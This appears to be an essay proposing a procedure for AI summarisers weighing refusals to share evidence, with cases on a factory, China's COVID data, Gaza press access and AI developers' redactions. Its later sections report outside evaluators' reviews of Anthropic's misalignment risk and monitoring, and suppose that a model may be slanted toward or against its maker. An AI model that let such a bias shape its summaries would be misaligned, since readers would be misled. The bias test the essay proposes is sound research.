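No developer seems to have published a procedure for these cases. The one below is a proposal that nobody has tested on a model. It requires facts that outsiders can look up, because a general instruction to be sceptical tends to make models distrust good evidence along with bad.

1. Did anyone ask for access, who was it, and was the inspector independent? The model needs a source for the request and its terms. If nobody asked, nobody refused, and the summary can say only that no one has checked.
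2. Did the party control the evidence, and was it able to grant access? The answer may lie in ownership records, the text of a law the party cites, or reports of conditions at the site. If the party truly could not agree, the summary should say so and stop there.
3. What reason did it give, and does it refuse routinely? The model needs the party's own statement and its answers to earlier requests or, failing that, the habits of similar parties. It should also check whether anyone offered terms that met the objection.
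4. Which exact claim would the check have tested? The model should write the claim down first, and count the refusal towards that claim only.
5. What does the other evidence show, and does the other side also block checks? The model has to search for evidence from outside the blocked site, and for requests that the accuser turned down.
6. Would the answer be the same with the parties swapped? The model exchanges the names in its draft and leaves the facts alone. If it would now word the refusal differently, it must find a fact that justifies the difference or change the draft.

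Courts ask about much of this too, but a summariser can drop the question of legal duty.

A model should be careful about dismissing a request as vague, because people often can't explain why they need access until they have it. Cen, Ismael and Zheng call this a Catch-22 in *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026). One of their examples is TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA evidence in criminal cases. Courts declined to make its developer disclose the source code in 21 of 24 disputes. A New Jersey court ordered access after noting that the developer himself had written six of the seven validation studies. An audit of a similar program had already found a design choice that overstated the likelihood of guilt and could not be seen in the documentation. A court that declines to order disclosure has therefore not found that the program works.

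Cen and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can often replace another. For example, a company might keep its code private but let outsiders run the program on test cases. A party that refuses every substitute has much more to explain than one that refuses only the most intrusive request.

### Four levels of wording

The answers lead to one of four levels. In the factory case, each version starts with "Residents accuse the factory of dumping solvent, which the company denies." The table shows how each version continues.

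| Level | When it fits | What the summary adds | What would claim too much |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omit the refusal | Almost any innocent party would have refused, or better evidence has settled the question | Nothing | "No test has ever found solvent on the site." |
| Report it with the stated reason | The party could have agreed, but nobody knows how often innocent parties do | "The company refused to let a university laboratory take samples, saying that this would expose trade secrets." | "The company is stonewalling investigators." |
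| Say it lowers confidence in the denial | The denial depends on evidence that only the party holds, and its reason doesn't explain the refusal well | "The company says its own tests were clean, but it lets nobody check them, so they carry little weight." | "The company's denial is false." |
| Say it supports the accusation | Innocent parties in this position would normally agree | "The company usually admits inspectors but refused this time, even after the laboratory offered confidentiality. That makes dumping more likely, though nobody has tested the soil." | "The company is covering up its dumping." |

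Levels three and four both make the accusation more likely by making the denial less likely, but they differ in how far they can raise the suspicion. Suppose the company's own clean tests, taken at face value, would lower the suspicion from 30% to 20%. If nobody may check those tests, a reader can disregard them and go back to 30%. To go above 30%, the summariser needs some evidence that a dumping company would be clearly more likely to refuse than a clean one.

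"More likely" also means less than "probably," which would be wrong for the ordinary factory because its figure was only 46%.

If the model can't find out how the party or others like it usually respond, it should stay at the second level. This default will let some concealment pass. It also favours companies with no history, so a careful polluter could set up a new subsidiary for each site. Looking at the parent company's record can reduce this problem but not remove it.

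A refusal can also move up the scale when it is repeated. When the factory first turns the laboratory away and cites trade secrets, the summary reports the refusal and the reason. If the laboratory then offers to test only for solvent, keep everything else confidential and let the company choose among three accredited teams, trade secrets no longer explain a refusal. A second refusal would justify the third level, or the fourth if similar plants accept such terms.

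### China and the early COVID-19 data

In 2021, the World Health Organization set up an advisory group of 27 scientists to study, among other things, where the COVID-19 virus came from. WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (June 2025) found that most of the available scientific evidence supports a spillover from animals. The group could neither prove nor rule out a research-related accident because it lacked much of the information needed to assess one. In a later *Nature* article, reposted by the University of Nebraska Medical Center, 23 of the original members repeated that there can be no certainty until governments meet the outstanding requests for information.

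In well-documented requests, WHO asked China for hundreds of genetic sequences from early patients, more detail about the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about the work and biosafety conditions in the city's laboratories. China has not shared this material.

China's National Health Commission replied that the group had found no new evidence and nothing that contradicted the 2021 joint WHO-China study. CGTN's *China's NHC denies part of WHO panel's assessment on COVID-19 origins* (2025) also quotes its complaint of "manipulation and influence from certain countries and individuals." In 2021 the head of the Chinese team said that Chinese law barred some data from leaving the country, but that foreign experts could look at it in Wuhan. Privacy is a fair reason to protect patients' files but doesn't explain withholding a list of animals.

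The fourth question matters most here because the three requests test different claims. Laboratory records bear on a research accident, market records on infected animals. In early 2023 Chinese scientists briefly uploaded data from samples taken at a Wuhan market in 2020. According to SBS's *WHO urges China to release all data after new clue found*, the sequences suggested that raccoon dogs had been there and might have been infected. So at least some of the data that outsiders had waited three years for was consistent with an animal origin. A government might want to avoid blame for its wildlife trade as much as for its laboratories. If it would stay silent in either case, its silence hardly favours one explanation over the other.

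Other governments have withheld evidence too. The advisory group asked Germany and the United States for information, including data behind government reports on the virus's origin, but had not received everything it needed. The group's chair, Marietjie Venter, said the intelligence reports it did assess "tended to be very speculative," according to Health Policy Watch. Spy agencies keep most of their sources secret whether their conclusions are right or wrong, so their secrecy is little evidence of who is right. But accusations and denials that nobody can check deserve the same treatment.

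On the whole, the evidence justifies the third level for one narrow point, which is that Chinese assurances that laboratory staff were not infected carry less weight while WHO can't see the health records it requested. For the larger question, a fair summary would be: "Most published evidence points to an animal origin. WHO's advisers could not properly assess whether there was a laboratory accident, because China has not supplied the records they asked for. The advisers also lack the data behind some German and American reports." Saying that China's silence points to a laboratory leak would claim too much. Saying "There is no evidence of a laboratory leak" would also be misleading unless the summary added that the advisers could not see the records.

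### Foreign journalists and Gaza

Israel has not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently since the war began in October 2023. In October 2026 the government told the High Court that they still needed a military escort to enter, as reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Foreign journalists still cannot enter Gaza without military escort, Israel says*. The government cited continuing security concerns, according to The Yeshiva World's *GAZA MEDIA RESTRICTIONS*. The Foreign Press Association had asked the court to allow entry while the case was pending, make the state formally justify the restrictions, or hold an urgent hearing.

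Reporting from Gaza is dangerous. More than 200 journalists have died there during the war, nearly all of them Palestinian. But Persico (2026) reports in *The Gaza Strip Will Remain Closed to Independent Entry by International Journalists* (in Hebrew) that the petitioners call the policy unprecedented, even compared with other severe wars of recent decades. By April 2026, the court had postponed the hearing 11 times. If the petitioners are right about other wars, most governments in Israel's position let reporters take the risk, and security is a weaker explanation for the policy than it first appears.

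Israel has also restricted other visitors. Gulf Times' *Israel top court strikes down ban on ICRC prison visits* (2026) covers a Supreme Court ruling that the state must let the Red Cross visit Palestinian prisoners. Critics may see these restrictions as a habit of concealment, while supporters may see them as habitual wartime caution.

Suppose a user asks whether a particular air strike killed civilians. Israel had closed Gaza before the strike and would have kept it closed whatever the bomb hit, so the closure is almost no evidence about that strike. It still belongs in the summary because it explains why foreign reporters haven't checked. A fair wording at the second level is "The army denies the report. Israel admits foreign journalists only under military escort, citing security, so they cannot investigate independently." A refusal would be stronger evidence if the army declared the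 area safe and still turned away experts who asked to see the building that was hit.

An escorted visit gives reporters some access, but the army helps decide what they see. A summary that mentions what they found should also mention the escort.

Hamas has obstructed reporters too. In 2014 the Foreign Press Association publicly protested Hamas's treatment of foreign journalists in Gaza. A summariser should therefore consider what pressure local witnesses may be under, but Palestinian reporters, aid workers and satellite images still provide evidence. "Israel keeps reporters out to hide war crimes" asserts a motive that the ban doesn't reveal. "No independent journalist has confirmed the deaths" errs in the other direction, because it omits that Israel prevents foreign journalists from checking and disregards Palestinian ones.

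### AI developers and safety evidence

AI companies now sometimes show outside evaluators evidence that they keep from the public. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive. The company therefore gives evaluators deep access and has them publish their conclusions. One of these evaluators is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models.

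AI companies normally withhold technical details. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes how information about commercial models has become scarce as companies protect their competitive advantages. So a company's silence about its training methods is poor evidence that the methods are unsafe. Outsiders with ordinary access can still show that a model sometimes does something harmful, but they can't reliably show why.

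In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (models acting on aims their developers didn't intend) as low. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They thought the rating was probably right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report, which they thought fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

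Outsiders rarely learn what a party has withheld. Here, reviewers saw the withheld evidence, and at least on monitoring, it was worse for the company than what it published. No adverse inference is needed, because the reviewers have described how the evidence affected them. Their description justifies less confidence in the public account of the monitoring, but not rejecting the overall rating, which they tentatively accepted.

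Some facts count in Anthropic's favour. It had the right to veto or redact the review and made no redactions. It also published bad news about itself. Its report disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier (an automated filter), and the gap worsened one of its risk ratings, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

A different kind of withholding came up in November. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason fits the material, because competitors would want details of how to make faster progress. METR adds that much of the redacted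 evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't guess how it would have changed their views.

These redactions concern the speed of progress, and the October examples concern monitoring. Combining them as proof that "Anthropic hides safety problems" would ignore the fourth question. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

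Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. The paper gives no reason for the decision. A summary could report this, but without a reason or a record of how other companies respond to such requests, it should not infer anything from the decision.

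The evaluators' independence also needs checking. Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but used the models for free, and that one team member had declined a job offer from the company. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. The terms Anthropic announced in October should help. In the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic Lets Independent Researchers Look "Under the Hood"*, Syzov (2026) explains that the company gave up its veto, may redact only certain categories of information, and lets METR say publicly whether a redaction is justified. For the November assessment, however, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public.

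Evaluators can make a summariser's job much easier by saying whether the missing material matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. A model should look for a statement like this before treating a blacked-out page as suspicious.

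A fair summary of the misalignment dispute would be: "Anthropic rates the risk as low. METR, which saw confidential evidence, tentatively agrees, but thinks the company's monitoring is weaker than its public evidence suggests." Both "independent experts confirmed that the models are safe" and "Anthropic hid proof that its models are dangerous" would be overstatements.

### When a model describes its own maker

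Users will also ask Claude this question about redactions by Anthropic, its maker. Training may have made Claude too lenient towards Anthropic, or too harsh in order to seem impartial, and Claude can't reliably tell whether it has either bias. Asking a competitor's model doesn't solve this, because the competitor may benefit from a harsh answer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* includes a section called "Claude's review of this risk assessment." Such a review may catch mistakes, but Claude isn't independent, because Anthropic trained it. A summariser should give the review about as much weight as a careful internal check, and more only if outsiders can confirm its findings.

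A model in this position should disclose the connection in its answer: "Anthropic, which made me, redacted much of this evidence." It should then put the findings of outside evaluators ahead of its maker's account, and not suggest it has inside knowledge. The swap in the sixth question is more important for this model than for any other summariser. If Claude would write "refused to disclose" about OpenAI, it should not write "protected confidential information" about Anthropic on the same facts.

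A model's own assurance that it has done this is weak evidence, so other people should run the comparison. They could invent a dispute about withheld safety tests and ask each company's model to summarise four versions, identical except that the developer is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or a fictional firm. Raters who can't see the names would place each summary on the four levels. The fictional firm provides a baseline for detecting undue harshness as well as favouritism. Researchers can do this through ordinary paid access, without asking the developer for permission, but they would have to repeat it after each update because the results apply only to the version they tested.
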